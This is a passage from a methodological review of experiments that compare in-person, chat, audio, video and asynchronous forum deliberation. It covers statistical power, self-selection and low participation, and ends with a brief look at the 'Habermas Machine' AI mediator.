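Min asked students before and after the discussion how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that students should be allowed to carry concealed handguns on campus for self-defence. The average went from 1.52 to 1.41 in the in-person groups and from 2.13 to 2.17 in the chat groups. These changes are too small for their opposite directions to mean much. Multiplied by the number of students, they amount to a total drop of three points among the 27 in-person students and a total rise of one point among the 24 chat students, which a single student could have caused.

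The topic left little room for a different result, because most students strongly opposed the proposal from the start. The in-person average could have fallen by at most 0.52 points before reaching the bottom of the scale. Only 13 of the 51 students who deliberated changed their position, and most of those came to hold their existing view more strongly. The average opinions in the two formats also started 0.61 points apart, which was more than either average shifted. An experiment on a question that divided the students would have better tested whether online chat and in-person conversation change minds to the same extent.

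Participants in the Community Forum rated several statements about medical evidence from 1 to 5. The table gives each method's effect compared with reading alone, and an asterisk again marks statistical significance.

| Statement or theme | Brief in-person | Long in-person | Mixed | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is important to know about the medical evidence | 0.04 | 0.27* | 0.11* | 0.14* |
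| Research matters more than the doctor's knowledge of the patient | 0.19* | 0.17 | 0.22* | 0.05 |
| Evidence should come before preferences | 0.00 | 0.23* | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The audio groups changed their views on the importance of knowing the evidence more than the brief in-person groups did, although every group had begun at about 4.4 out of 5 and few people would object to the idea. Only the long panels changed their views on the most demanding statement, that evidence should come before what patients and doctors prefer. Three other questions were about choosing between local hospitals and hospitals that treat more patients and have better results. No method changed those answers significantly, even though every group had discussed that case. Carman and colleagues suggest that the case was too complex, because following the evidence could mean harming a town's own hospital.

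Chance could explain the difference between the brief in-person groups and the audio groups on the statement about research and doctors. The gap is 0.14 points, and its margin of uncertainty, on the same rough calculation as before, is about 0.17. The asterisks mark whether each method's own effect was significant, so they don't establish that meeting in person changes minds on this statement while talking online does not.

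### Participants' experience

The largest difference Min found between the formats was in how respectful the discussion seemed. On a scale from 1 to 7, in-person students rated respect for differing viewpoints at 6.22 on average, compared with 4.96 in the chat. They also rated equal opportunity to speak somewhat higher. After an informal look at the transcripts, Min thought the chat groups had been more candid and their debates more heated, possibly because they could not see one another. An experiment on disagreement in chat and in person, covered with the other transcript studies, examined this question directly.

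Min also measured political efficacy, the students' sense that they understood school issues and were qualified to take part in school affairs. On a scale from 3 to 21, the in-person students averaged 15.96, the chat students 15.29 and the control group 12.40. Part of this effect may not be a gain in political confidence, because one of the three items was about being better informed on school issues than other students, and people who have just read a briefing on a school issue have good reason to agree. In-person students were also significantly more willing than the control group to take part in school politics. The chat students fell between the two and did not differ significantly from the control group.

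In the Community Forum, participants in the audio groups gave the lowest ratings for the value of the event and for its effect on their opinions. The differences were small (for value, 3.5 out of 4 versus 3.6 or 3.7 in the other groups), and Carman and colleagues did not test them. Showers and colleagues found that participants in the audio groups shared the talking about as unequally as those in the long in-person panels and somewhat more unequally than those in the other in-person sessions. A few people dominated the written forum, where posting was optional.

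About a third of the people assigned to the audio groups never took part, compared with 9 per cent of the control group, and people without any college education were less likely to take part. If those who did were unusually keen, the comparison with the control group would make the audio format look better than it is. Even so, the audio groups learned no more than people who only read.

### How small a difference each study could detect

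The smallest true difference between two formats that researchers have a good chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where SD is the standard deviation of people's scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two formats. The figure of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, for an 80 per cent chance of reaching it. The knowledge scores of Min's two deliberating groups had a combined standard deviation of 0.98 questions, which gives

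2.8 × 0.98 × √(1/27 + 1/24) ≈ 0.77 questions.

If talking had raised students' scores by half a question more than chat, Min's experiment would more likely than not have failed to detect it. The observed difference was 0.13 questions in favour of chat, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.33 in favour of talking to 0.59 in favour of chat. The two formats would therefore fail an equivalence test with a margin of half a question but pass one with a margin of a whole question. Even if talking were better by 0.33 questions, the chat students would have kept most of their lead over the control group.

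Min gives no standard deviation for opinion change. If each of the 13 students who changed position moved by one point, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 and the smallest detectable difference about 0.4 points. If some moved further, both would be larger. The in-person average could have fallen only 0.52 points further, so Min was unlikely to detect an effect on opinion.

The studies used different scales, so their results are easier to compare in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The last column is based on the same assumption as the calculations for the Finnish trial, that 5 per cent of the variation is between small groups.

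| Comparison | People | Smallest detectable difference (SD) | Allowing for small groups (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min: in person and text chat | 27 and 24 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Community Forum: brief in-person and audio | 272 and 251 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Community Forum: long in-person and audio | 96 and 251 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Finland, 2023: in person and automated video | 200 and 237 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Min could reliably detect only large differences. The other comparisons could detect medium ones, which Carman and colleagues considered sufficient for their purpose. They thought that, because the methods differ so much in cost, a sponsor choosing between them would not care about smaller differences. A researcher who wants to substitute one format for another needs more precision. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 people in each format, or 570 if they deliberate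 in groups of ten and influence one another as assumed here.

### What chat and audio can tell us about video

Video restores the faces and voices that chat removes. If online deliberation is weaker because these cues are missing, video should fall between chat and meeting in person, and any format effect that is small for chat should be even smaller for video. Min's result on knowledge would then give some reason for optimism about video. The lower ratings for respect are also less worrying for video, because people may well be more polite when they can see whom they are answering.

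But a video call differs from a text chat, where everyone can type at once and scroll back to reread an argument. On a call, people have to take turns, so nine people who share 90 minutes equally get ten minutes each. A video call could therefore do worse than both a chat and an in-person meeting, if it combines the turn-taking of a meeting with the distance of a chat.

In this respect the audio groups are a closer match, since they also took turns to speak live from separate places. They did poorly on knowledge, but in the Finnish trial, which used trained moderators and took place over one weekend, the Zoom groups learned about as much as those in the hotel. This suggests that light facilitation or the weekly schedule, rather than distance itself, explains the audio groups' poor result, although seeing faces may also have helped the Zoom groups.

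People have also become used to meeting online. Carman and colleagues deliberately accepted participants with limited computer skills in 2012, and some of those people would probably find a call easier now. Organizers have learned to plan for technical trouble. In *Online deliberation is not worse*, an interview from the COVID-19 pandemic, Kimmo Grönlund describes preparing a citizens' assembly on Zoom, with a moderator and a technical facilitator in each group of eight to ten and a trial run for every group a few days before. He argues that moving online need not lower the quality of the discussion, and cites his own earlier experiments. Small or non-randomized studies can support this claim, because a few good online events are enough to show that quality need not suffer, but they can't establish that a typical video call leads people to the same opinions as a meeting in person.

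## Comparisons of separate online and in-person events

The earlier Finnish study of nuclear power could not separate the effect of format from differences in participants and occasions. Neither could a pair of US polls on foreign policy, a Japanese test of the Stanford platform, or a national survey of Americans who had chosen to join discussions. The US polls come closest to a fair comparison, and their published tables give some idea of how large the problem is.

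### Two polls on US foreign policy

*Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar, 2004) reports on the first online Deliberative Poll and an in-person one run alongside it in the winter before the Iraq war. Both covered military intervention, foreign aid, trade, the promotion of democracy and the global environment. All participants received the same briefing, answered nearly the same questions and took the final survey in the same week of January 2003. Trained moderators led the groups in both formats. The online participants talked over an audio link, using software that queued them for the microphone.

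| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| People | 340, in 24 groups | 280, in 15 groups |
| Recruitment | New national random sample | Random sample from a standing survey panel |
| Schedule | One weekend in Philadelphia, 10–12 January | Two one-hour sessions a week for four weeks, starting in December |
| Experts | Live panels | Answers posted on a website |
| Control group | Separate sample, surveyed only afterwards | 219 panel members, surveyed before and after |

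The panel belonged to Knowledge Networks, a market research firm. Online participants who had no computer received one, and the others received cash. Stanford News Service's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues* gives slightly different details, including a control group of 303 and a six-week schedule with a holiday break.

Luskin and colleagues combined the survey questions into nine measures of opinion, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the averages of these measures multiplied by 100. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Small mismatches come from rounding.

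| Opinion | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Increase foreign aid | 47.8 → 72.4 (+24.6*) | 31.2 → 41.1 (+9.8*) |
| Engage with problems abroad | 74.4 → 84.9 (+10.5*) | 66.5 → 68.4 (+1.9) |
| Fight poverty and suffering | 58.9 → 68.3 (+9.4*) | 44.8 → 47.8 (+3.0*) |
| Promote democracy | 63.3 → 68.7 (+5.4*) | 51.1 → 53.6 (+2.5*) |
| Act together with other countries | 73.3 → 78.6 (+5.3*) | 73.5 → 74.8 (+1.2) |
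| Protect human rights | 70.1 → 72.7 (+2.6*) | 58.4 → 63.0 (+4.6*) |
| Fight terrorism | 80.0 → 82.1 (+2.1*) | 80.5 → 80.0 (−0.5) |
| Extend free trade | 49.2 → 47.8 (−1.4) | 34.8 → 39.6 (+4.7*) |
| Protect the environment | 77.8 → 77.1 (−0.7) | 68.6 → 71.5 (+2.9*) |
| **Average size of the shift** | **6.9** | **3.5** |

Luskin and colleagues call the two patterns of change "strikingly similar". This describes the direction of change better than its size, since online and in-person participants did not move significantly in opposite directions on any measure. The in-person participants moved twice as far on average, and the shifts differed significantly on eight of the nine measures. The foreign aid question contributes a lot to the average, partly because it had only three possible answers, so anyone who changed their answer moved at least 50 points. Without it, the averages are 4.7 in person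 and 2.7 online.

The in-person participants also learned more. On nine factual questions, the share of correct answers rose from 35 to 47 per cent in person and from 37 to 41 per cent online. Participants gained about one question in person and a third of a question online. The gap between the formats is almost the same, about 8 percentage points, in a comparison with the control groups on the seven questions that everyone answered.

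Knowledge and opinion change were more closely connected online. On five of the six measures that moved significantly online, people who scored higher on the final knowledge test moved further in the general direction of change. In person, this was true of only one measure out of seven. Only two of the factual questions concerned war or security, and Luskin and colleagues suspect that the in-person groups in Philadelphia talked mostly about the coming war. If so, the participants may have learned things that changed their minds but were not on the test.

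Opinions within the small groups also converged slightly more often in person. The spread of opinion narrowed in 64 per cent of cases online and 73 per cent in person (the figure in the paper's text; its table gives 65). This does not show that members were giving in to their group, because people whose first answer is extreme tend to give a more moderate one the second time, whoever they have been talking to. When the researchers controlled for each person's starting opinion, the average opinion of the rest of the group predicted change on one of nine measures online and on none in person.

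### How the people and the occasions differed

The two samples held different opinions before deliberating. On seven of the nine measures, the in-person participants started well above the online participants, and on all seven the online participants finished below where the in-person participants had started. On foreign aid, the two groups were 17 points apart before deliberating and 31 points apart afterwards. A researcher who used the final averages as a standard of considered opinion would be measuring the difference between the samples as much as any effect of the format.

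Some of the starting gap probably arose because in-person participants had to be willing to spend a weekend in Philadelphia discussing foreign policy. But the control groups, who did not have to travel, differed in the same direction (66.5 and 58.3 on human rights, for instance), so the methods of sampling and interviewing may also have contributed.

Comparing changes in opinion rather than final opinions removes the starting gap only if both samples would have changed by the same amount in the same format. People who travel to a convention may be more interested in the subject and more willing to change their minds. They may also have less room to change if their interest has already led them to an internationalist view. Statistical adjustment cannot determine which of these applied.

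Luskin and colleagues also compared each set of participants with its control group after the event. The formats look much more alike on this comparison, differing significantly on only one of the six available measures, engagement with problems abroad. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the three missing measures include foreign aid, which had the largest gap. Self-selection also affects the estimates directly. The in-person participants ended 17 points above their control group on engagement, but they had already been 6 points above that level before the event. The organizers surveyed this control group only once, so we cannot tell whether its opinions had changed in the meantime.

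The events also differed in other ways. Online participants had at most eight hours of discussion, in short sessions interrupted by Christmas, while the Philadelphia groups talked for much longer stretches and could continue over meals and drinks. The online groups had about 19 people each, compared with 14 in Philadelphia, so each person had less time to speak. The two events had different experts, who answered different questions. The in-person event took place closer to the decision to go to war, and the researchers had the impression that its discussions were more partisan and emotional.

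The schedule may explain much of the difference in learning. Distance alone is an unlikely cause, because the Zoom groups in the 2023 Finnish trial did well. Light facilitation may explain the poor result of the Community Forum's audio groups, but it is an unlikely cause here because the online foreign-policy groups had trained moderators. The more likely causes are the spacing of the sessions, the shorter total time and the lack of video. Luskin and colleagues expected that online discussion, if it went on long enough, would have more effect than a weekend in person.

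Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar say in a later conference abstract, *Online versus Face-to-Face Deliberation*, that they expect the effects of online deliberation to be "similar but smaller". They had already found this pattern in 2004, so the same data can't test their expectation. The randomized trial in Finland, where opinions also moved furthest in person, is better support.

### The Stanford platform in Tokyo

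The claim that automated moderation can match human moderators is based largely on a comparison between two events in Japan. Stanford University's *Tokyo-city wide online Deliberative Poll* describes the online event, which researchers from Hong Kong, Kyoto and Texas held over a weekend in April 2020 to discuss solar energy in Tokyo. Gelauff and colleagues reported in 2023 that the online platform performed "on par" with an earlier in-person deliberation on a very similar topic.

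The earlier event was probably the 2012 national energy poll, because one of the platform's developers used that poll for a second comparison with Tokyo. *Public Participation in Decision-Making on Energy Policy* explains that the Japanese government held it as part of a "National Discussion" after the Fukushima nuclear accident. About 285 randomly selected people from across the country considered three options for nuclear power, with help from eight experts. Both events concerned energy, but solar panels in Tokyo and nuclear power after a disaster are not equally divisive topics, and the residents of one city are a different population from the whole of Japan.

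The claim of parity covers participants' ratings and speaking patterns. Gelauff and colleagues wrote in 2026 that satisfaction was similar at the two events. In the 2023 chapter, they also offered "preliminary evidence" that men and women took part more equally on the platform than in person, and reported that participation was fairly equal across levels of income and education. A queue and a 45-second limit would probably make participation more equal, since they make it hard for anyone to dominate. But we can learn little from equal speaking time about what people said or whether it changed anyone's mind.

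The developers' summaries of the parity study do not mention any comparison of opinion change. Stanford University's *Results of Deliberative Polling® Energy and Environmental Policy Options in Japan* (2012) includes changes in both opinion and knowledge at the in-person event. Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly at that event. It is hard to see what a matching result in Tokyo would be, because a 10-point rise in support for solar power would not be the same outcome as a 10-point rise in support for closing every nuclear plant, even if the two formats worked equally well.

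Siu and Wakao, in *Effectiveness of Deliberation Using AI-Assisted Online Platform*, set out to compare the quality of discussion at the 2012 and 2020 events by analysing transcripts. This would test the claim of parity more directly than ratings do, but their abstract does not give the results of the comparison.

Attendance also complicates the comparison. The platform's records list 157 people whom the organizers assigned to rooms in Tokyo and a total of 256 hours spent in those rooms, an average of 1.6 hours per person out of a scheduled 2.8. Some people may not have turned up or may have left early, and some groups may have finished ahead of schedule.

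For opinion change, the developers cite two randomized trials, both still under review when they wrote. They describe the Finnish trial as finding similar shifts in all three formats. That description fits the results on drugs better than those on fuel. The other trial, held in Nepal in 2025 on agricultural policy, used an audio-only version of the platform. They say the Finnish findings "mostly hold" there.

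### A survey of people who had deliberated

Baek, Wojcieszak and Delli Carpini (2012), in *Online versus face-to-face deliberation*, used a telephone survey from February and March 2003 that asked Americans about discussions they had already taken part in. The survey included a national sample of 1,001 adults and an extra 500 people who had attended a meeting about a public issue. In all, 674 respondents had taken part only in person, 23 only online and 82 in both ways.

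Few of these discussions would count as deliberation by the standard of a Deliberative Poll. The in-person ones could be any meeting about a public issue, including one that respondents had organized themselves. The online ones took place in chat rooms, message boards and similar groups, so they mixed live and asynchronous writing. Participants in either format had not necessarily received balanced information.

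The 82 people who had deliberated both online and in person are the most informative. On scales from 0 to 10, they rated the range of viewpoints at 6.6 online and 4.8 in person. Their ratings of how often they came to understand other views better were almost the same, at 5.9 online and 6.0 in person. About a third said that their last online discussion had ended in a decision on what to do, compared with two-thirds for their last in-person meeting.

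The last result may have little to do with the medium. Respondents also said that reaching agreement was a less important aim of the online discussions (5.3, compared with 7.0). A neighbourhood meeting about crime usually has to end with a plan, whereas a message board on the subject can go on indefinitely. Even people who have experienced both formats are therefore comparing discussions that differ in more than their medium.

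Baek and colleagues also conclude that online discussion provokes more anger, citing people who had deliberated both ways. These respondents gave online discussion a higher anger score (3.9) than in-person discussion (3.5), but the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. The significant difference was between their online score and the 2.8 given by people who had deliberated only in person. These are different people, so the gap could reflect who goes online to argue about politics. Results for people who had deliberated only online are even less reliable because there were only 23 of them, and the 9 per cent who took action afterwards were two people.

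These self-reports are good evidence about who joins such discussions, why they join and how they remember them. They can't show whether people really met a wider range of views online or only noticed disagreement more. The survey also did not measure opinions or knowledge before and after the discussions, so it can't show whether either changed. For example, people who had only joined discussions online knew less about politics than those who had also joined discussions in person, but they may have known less to begin with. Baek and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their findings as tentative.

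### Why good ratings can be misleading

In the Finnish trial, people under automated moderation were less satisfied than those who met in person, but in Japan, satisfaction with automated moderation was about the same as at an in-person event.

Participants in both Finland and Japan attended only one format, so they could say whether they liked it but not whether they would have liked another better. In Finland, however, random assignment should have given the groups similar expectations and standards on average, so a gap between their ratings is good evidence of a difference between the formats. When the country, topic, year and participants change along with the format, any of them can create a gap or cancel one out.

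Suppose automated moderation always lowers satisfaction by 12 percentage points. An in-person poll on a bitter national dispute satisfies 84 per cent of participants. A later online poll with automated moderation covers a milder local question that would have satisfied 95 per cent in person, so it satisfies 83 per cent. The two events look about equally good, even though the software lowered satisfaction with the second by 12 points. If the topics were reversed, satisfaction would be 23 points lower online, and the software would look far worse than it is.

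The wording of the question also affects these comparisons. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* reports that 85.6 per cent of participants in the 2012 Japanese poll found the event "very useful". In Finland, the gap between the in-person and automated groups was 12 points when "fairly satisfied" was included, but 31 points for "very satisfied" alone. Most people who spend a weekend at an event rate it well, so a question whose top category is easy to choose can make very different experiences look alike.

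Small numbers could also hide a real difference. If 157 people answered in Tokyo and 285 in 2012, and about 90 per cent of them were satisfied, the smallest difference that the comparison could reliably detect is

2.8 × √(0.9 × 0.1 × 1.45 × (1/157 + 1/285)) ≈ 0.10,

where 1.45 again allows for the influence of group members on one another. A gap as large as Finland's 12 points would be only just within reach.

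Finally, ratings come only from people who stay to the end. According to Gelauff and colleagues, published reports usually count only those who completed the surveys both before and after an event. Their records for the Finnish trial list 266 people assigned to rooms on the platform, while the final report counts 237. Some of the difference may be people who logged in under two names. If the rest left because they disliked the software, even the lower Finnish ratings are too favourable. This bias is likely to be larger online, because a video call is easier to leave than an in-person event.

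Participants could compare formats directly if they tried two of them on similar topics, in random order. Opinions from the first session might carry over to the second, so such a study would be better evidence of which format people prefer than of how much each changes their minds.

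## Live discussion compared with written exchange over time

Almost all the online discussions in the studies so far were live. The Community Forum's mixed method included a written forum, but it came between two in-person meetings, so its effect can't be separated from theirs.

Whether timing matters when everyone takes part online is a separate question from whether an asynchronous forum changes opinions at all, because a forum could produce better arguments than a live chat without changing anyone's opinion. The experiments that compared live with asynchronous discussion measured how people argued, and the largest experiment that measured opinions had no live group.

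### Live and asynchronous discussion online

In November 2013, Strandberg and Berg ran an online experiment with 50 people in Finland. Participants held discussions either live or asynchronously, and either anonymously or knowing who the others were. Each of the four combinations had about 12 people, but the numbers were uneven because some people dropped out just before the discussion.

Strandberg and Berg measured the quality of the discussion, not what participants thought or knew afterwards. In *Online discussion could foster more democratically focused citizens*, Strandberg lists what theorists look for in a good discussion, including reasons for opinions, responses to other people, reflection, sincerity, respect and equal participation. Strandberg and Berg found that asynchronous discussion had the most positive influence on quality, a result they consider clear. Anonymity made little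 difference, and they found only one weak interaction between anonymity and timing.

With 25 people in each timing condition, the formula used for the earlier experiments gives a smallest detectable difference of

2.8 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.79 standard deviations,

which is as large as in Min's experiment with text chat. An observed difference would have to exceed about 0.55 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. If the true advantage of asynchronous discussion were 0.2, an experiment of this size could detect it only by overestimating it almost threefold. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. The weak interactions tell us even less, because the smallest detectable interaction is about 1.6 standard deviations.

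These figures also treat the 50 people as independent. Twelve people make up one or two discussions of ordinary size, so the whole experiment probably had fewer than ten discussions.

Davies and Chandler describe a conference paper by Tucey (2010) that compared discussions of global warming and stem cells held in person, live online and in an online forum that stayed open for 24 hours. People in the two online formats expressed a wider variety of views and took part more equally than those who met in person. But the in-person discussions were of higher quality, and participants enjoyed them more and referred more often to personal experience.

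Participation was more equal in the 24-hour forum than in the live one, but the discussion was less interactive. Participants repeated points and stated their positions, and they responded to each other less. Davies and Chandler take this as a sign of weaker "grounding", meaning that people were less sure whether others had understood them. In their summary, they give the direction of these differences but not their size, and they don't report whether opinions changed.

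Similar differences appeared in three text forums that the Dutch town of Hoogeveen started in 2001 and 2002. Posts in the asynchronous forum averaged 179 words, compared with 30 and 46 in the two live forums. The asynchronous forum had more replies but more verbal attacks, while mutual understanding seemed slightly better in the live forums. This was not an experiment, so the forums may have attracted different people. One of the live forums also had much stricter rules about what people could post.

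### Why the results on quality seem to conflict

Strandberg and Berg found better discussion in the asynchronous format, whereas Tucey found less dialogue there. Both results could be right, because discussion quality has several aspects, and the same format may improve some and worsen others. Suppose five residents discuss closing a road to cars. In a forum, each writes 180 words with a claim, two reasons and a reply to an obvious objection, but none returns to read the others' posts. In a live chat, they exchange 30-word messages that contain few full arguments, but a shopkeeper's worry about deliveries leads someone to suggest opening the road before 10 a.m. The forum would score higher on how well people justify their claims, and the chat on how often they take up each other's points.

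The number of replies can also be a poor measure of interaction, because a reply may answer an argument, repeat the writer's own position or insult someone. The asynchronous forum in Hoogeveen had more replies, yet Davies and Chandler group it with Tucey's 24-hour forum as less interactive than live discussion. In a live discussion, people can correct a misunderstanding before it turns into a quarrel. Davies and Chandler cite an experiment by Epley and Kruger (2005) in which email users often misread the tone of messages but believed they had understood it.

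The usual explanation for better arguments in a forum is that writers have more time to think. *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) reports two experiments on this idea, over minutes rather than days. The first, with 100 people, identified an optimal length of time to reflect before writing a short comment. The second, with 72 people, tested four website features that encouraged users to reflect for about that long. Users spent longer reflecting, but the quality of deliberation did not necessarily improve. In a forum, people who have several days to reply may spend little of that time thinking about what to write.

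The PICOLA project compared real-time online discussion with in-person discussion, then explored asynchronous discussion in a second phase. According to *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation*, the project's organizers never formally published the results of the deliberation.

### A large trial of an asynchronous forum

Evidence on whether such forums change opinions comes mainly from a British research team. Smith, John and Sturgis (2013), in *Taking Political Engagement Online*, report a trial in which they randomly assigned members of an online survey panel to different versions of a forum on antisocial behaviour by young people. The trial had 6,009 participants, according to Sturgis, Smith and colleagues, in *Deliberation and internet engagement*, an earlier paper that describes four treatment groups and two control groups:

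- **Forum (two groups).** Participants received information, could post their views, and could read and answer what others posted.
- **Posting only (two groups).** Participants received the same information and could post, but could not read or answer other people's posts.
- **Control (two groups).** These participants provided the comparison for the other four groups.

The posting-only groups are the most useful part of the design because, like the reading-only group in the Community Forum, they help separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the information. They also account for the possibility that people change their minds simply by writing down their views.

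Smith and colleagues found modest shifts in preferences among those who chose to contribute to the discussion. But contributors were "a small and self-selecting minority" and made little use of the background information. By the definition used here, people who post their views without reading the information are not fully deliberating, so even a clear shift would be weak evidence about considered opinion. The earlier paper made the stronger claim that deliberation shifted participants' views. Sturgis and colleagues also found that taking part tended to reinforce existing political inequalities. An organizer who opens a forum to thousands of people may end up with the opinions of people who were already the most politically active.

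Participation is harder to define for an online forum than for a weekend of in-person discussion. Some people who accept an invitation to a weekend don't come, but those who do are in the room for most of the discussion. Taking part in a forum can mean logging in once, reading a few posts, writing one, or coming back every day. The estimated effect depends heavily on which of these counts as participation.

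### How low participation hides an effect

Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a forum and 1,000 to a control group. An even division of 6,009 people into six groups would give groups of about this size. Only 10 per cent of those assigned to the forum write anything. Those 100 people move by an average of 0.5 points on a five-point scale, which is a substantial change, and the other 900 do not move at all. The average effect among everyone assigned is

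0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.05 points.

If answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045. The 95 per cent interval around the estimate runs from about −0.04 to 0.14. Because this interval includes zero, the result would not be statistically significant, but discussion in the forum could still have affected some participants.

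A larger sample can solve the problem, but the number of people required rises with the square of the dilution. The table's last column gives the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, if participants do not influence one another.

| Share who post | Effect on those who post | Average effect on everyone assigned | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
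| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 251 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 6,272 |

Comparing only the 100 people who posted with the whole control group would avoid the dilution but bias the result, because people who choose to post differ from those who don't. Suppose the scale measures support for tougher punishment, and the people who posted started at 4.0 while everyone else started at 3.0. The control group contains the same mixture of people and averages 3.1. After the discussion, those who posted average 4.5, which is 1.4 points above the control group, even though the forum moved them by only 0.5. Comparing changes in opinion would remove the starting gap but, as with the two foreign-policy polls, would not remove the other effects of self-selection.

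Sturgis and colleagues kept the benefit of random assignment by estimating the complier average causal effect, which is the effect on people who take part if offered the chance. In the simplest version, researchers divide the average effect on everyone assigned by the share who took part. In the example, 0.05 divided by 0.10 gives the correct answer of 0.5. The division also makes the interval ten times as wide, from about −0.4 to 1.4, so the method does not recover the precision lost to low participation.

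The estimate also depends on the assumption that the forum had no effect on people who did not take part. This may be false if the researchers define taking part as posting, because some people read without posting. Suppose another 200 people in the example only read, and move by 0.1 points each. The average effect rises to 0.07, and dividing by 0.10 gives 0.7, which exaggerates the effect on those who posted. Counting readers as participants would avoid this error, but the estimate would then be an average across people who posted and people who only read.

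Even a perfect estimate of this kind applies only to people who would take part. A researcher who wants to know a population's considered opinion would also need to know what the other 90 per cent would have thought if they had joined in, and could not learn this by recruiting more people to the same forum.

### Rules, moderators and the mix of opinions

In *Designing for democracy*, Strandberg (2014) reported an experiment with 70 people in Finland that compared an ordinary forum with one that had a moderator and rules encouraging deliberative norms. Half of the discussions were anonymous, and a control group used neither forum. Participants in the moderated forum changed their opinions and ended up agreeing with each other more than those in the ordinary forum. They also felt more competent in politics and thought better of how the political system worked and responded to citizens. Most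 of these effects were stronger when people were anonymous.

Strandberg surveyed participants only after the discussions. Random assignment allows comparison between the groups, but the survey could not measure how far each person had moved from an earlier answer. The claim that opinions changed therefore rests on differences between groups or on participants' own recollection. If the 70 people were divided evenly, each of the four kinds of discussion and the control group had 14. Closer agreement is also ambiguous, since people may agree because they have heard better arguments or because they want to avoid arguing with a group and its moderator.

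It is unclear from the article's abstract and Strandberg's public account of the experiment whether people wrote live or over several days. This article and the one on timing may report on some of the same discussions, since both experiments took place in Finland in autumn 2013 and both crossed their main comparison with anonymity. The sample sizes are also compatible, because a total of 70 people including a control group could include 50 people in discussions. If the discussions do overlap and the forum with rules also had a different schedule, part of the effect of the rules could be an effect of timing, or the reverse. It would therefore be risky to count the two articles as independent evidence.

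In a larger experiment in Singapore, reported in *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation*, Perrault and Zhang ran an asynchronous forum for three weeks. Participants discussed the country's low birth rate in the first week, foreign workers in the second and the integration of new citizens in the third. Before each discussion, they had to go through slides with data on the issue. They received 50 Singapore dollars and could earn up to 30 more by reading, posting and responding to others.

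A professionally recruited sample of 2,006 people answered the first survey. More than 1,200 of them were invited to the forum, but even with payment, only 510 logged in at least once. The original sample resembled the population, but those who logged in were younger and better educated. They wrote 6,508 posts, an average of about 12 each with a standard deviation of 36, so a small number of people wrote far more than the rest.

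Perrault and Zhang divided the participants among six forums. In three, moderators only kept basic order, for example by hiding offensive posts. In the other three, moderators also welcomed each participant and updated a map of the main arguments every day. They spent at least two hours a day on this, or more than 40 hours over the three weeks. Asynchronous discussion lets people participate at different times, but it can take much more of a moderator's time than a two-hour live session.

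Participants in the lightly moderated forums rated other people's contributions as more valid and citizen involvement in policymaking as more legitimate. Perceived fairness was also higher, but the difference was only marginally significant. All of these effects were small. Moderation accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

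The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from the number of participants, because each combination of moderation and opinion mix had only one forum. The analysis treats participants as independent, although people in the same forum read the same posts. If just 1 per cent of the variation in ratings lay between forums, with about 74 respondents in each, the variance of a forum's average would be 1 + 73 × 0.01 = 1.73 times as large as the analysis assumes. Neither effect of moderation would then be statistically significant. Perrault and Zhang's recommendation to keep moderation to a minimum goes further than these results support.

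They also varied the mix of opinions. In two forums, two-thirds of the members agreed with current population policies and the rest were neutral. In two others, two-thirds disagreed and the rest were neutral. The last two had equal numbers of people who agreed, disagreed and were neutral. Average ratings were on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Mostly agreed with policy | Mixed | Mostly disagreed with policy |
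|---|---|---|---|
| Policy legitimacy | 3.84 | 3.77 | 3.54 |
| Validity of others' contributions | 3.79 | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Procedural fairness | 3.85 | 3.69 | 3.55 |

The mixed forums did about as well as those where most people agreed with the policies, except on fairness. But the differences between the three kinds of forum may come from members' own views as well as from the mix of views in each forum. Someone who dislikes the government's population policies may think less of a discussion based on slides that the researchers prepared in consultation with a government agency, whoever else is in the forum. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people who disagreed with the policies in a mixed forum with people who disagreed just as much in a forum of like-minded members.

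Perrault and Zhang asked participants about existing policies before and after the discussion, so they collected data on opinion change, but their article analyses only the ratings of the experience. It shows that several hundred people can sustain a written discussion for three weeks and mostly enjoy it. It does not establish whether they changed their minds, or whether a live discussion would have changed them more.

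### Written exchange through an AI mediator

Newer systems replace the forum with a language model that collects what people write and drafts a common position. The best known is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The model uses these opinions to draft several statements that the whole group might support, and predicts how each member would rank them. The members then rate the statements and criticize the leading one in writing, and the model revises it based on their criticisms.

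Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators, and that views within the groups moved closer together. Both kinds of mediator worked in the same written format, so the comparison is evidence about which drafts better statements. It does not test whether people would reach the same opinions in conversation.

This format differs from both a live discussion and an ordinary forum because members react to a draft instead of answering each other. They may never see a particular person's reasons or find out how strongly that person holds them. A model used to find common ground may also leave out an argument that would have divided the group, even a good one. But nobody can dominate by writing 300 posts, and the process doesn't depend on members returning to reply to each other.

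The procedure also works in rounds, because the model can't draft a statement until everyone has given an opinion. A round could last ten minutes or three days, so researchers could fairly easily assign groups at random to a live or a slow version with the same model, question and instructions, and measure opinions before and after. This would isolate the effect of timing better than comparing a chat with a forum, where the slower pace also changes how people respond to one another.

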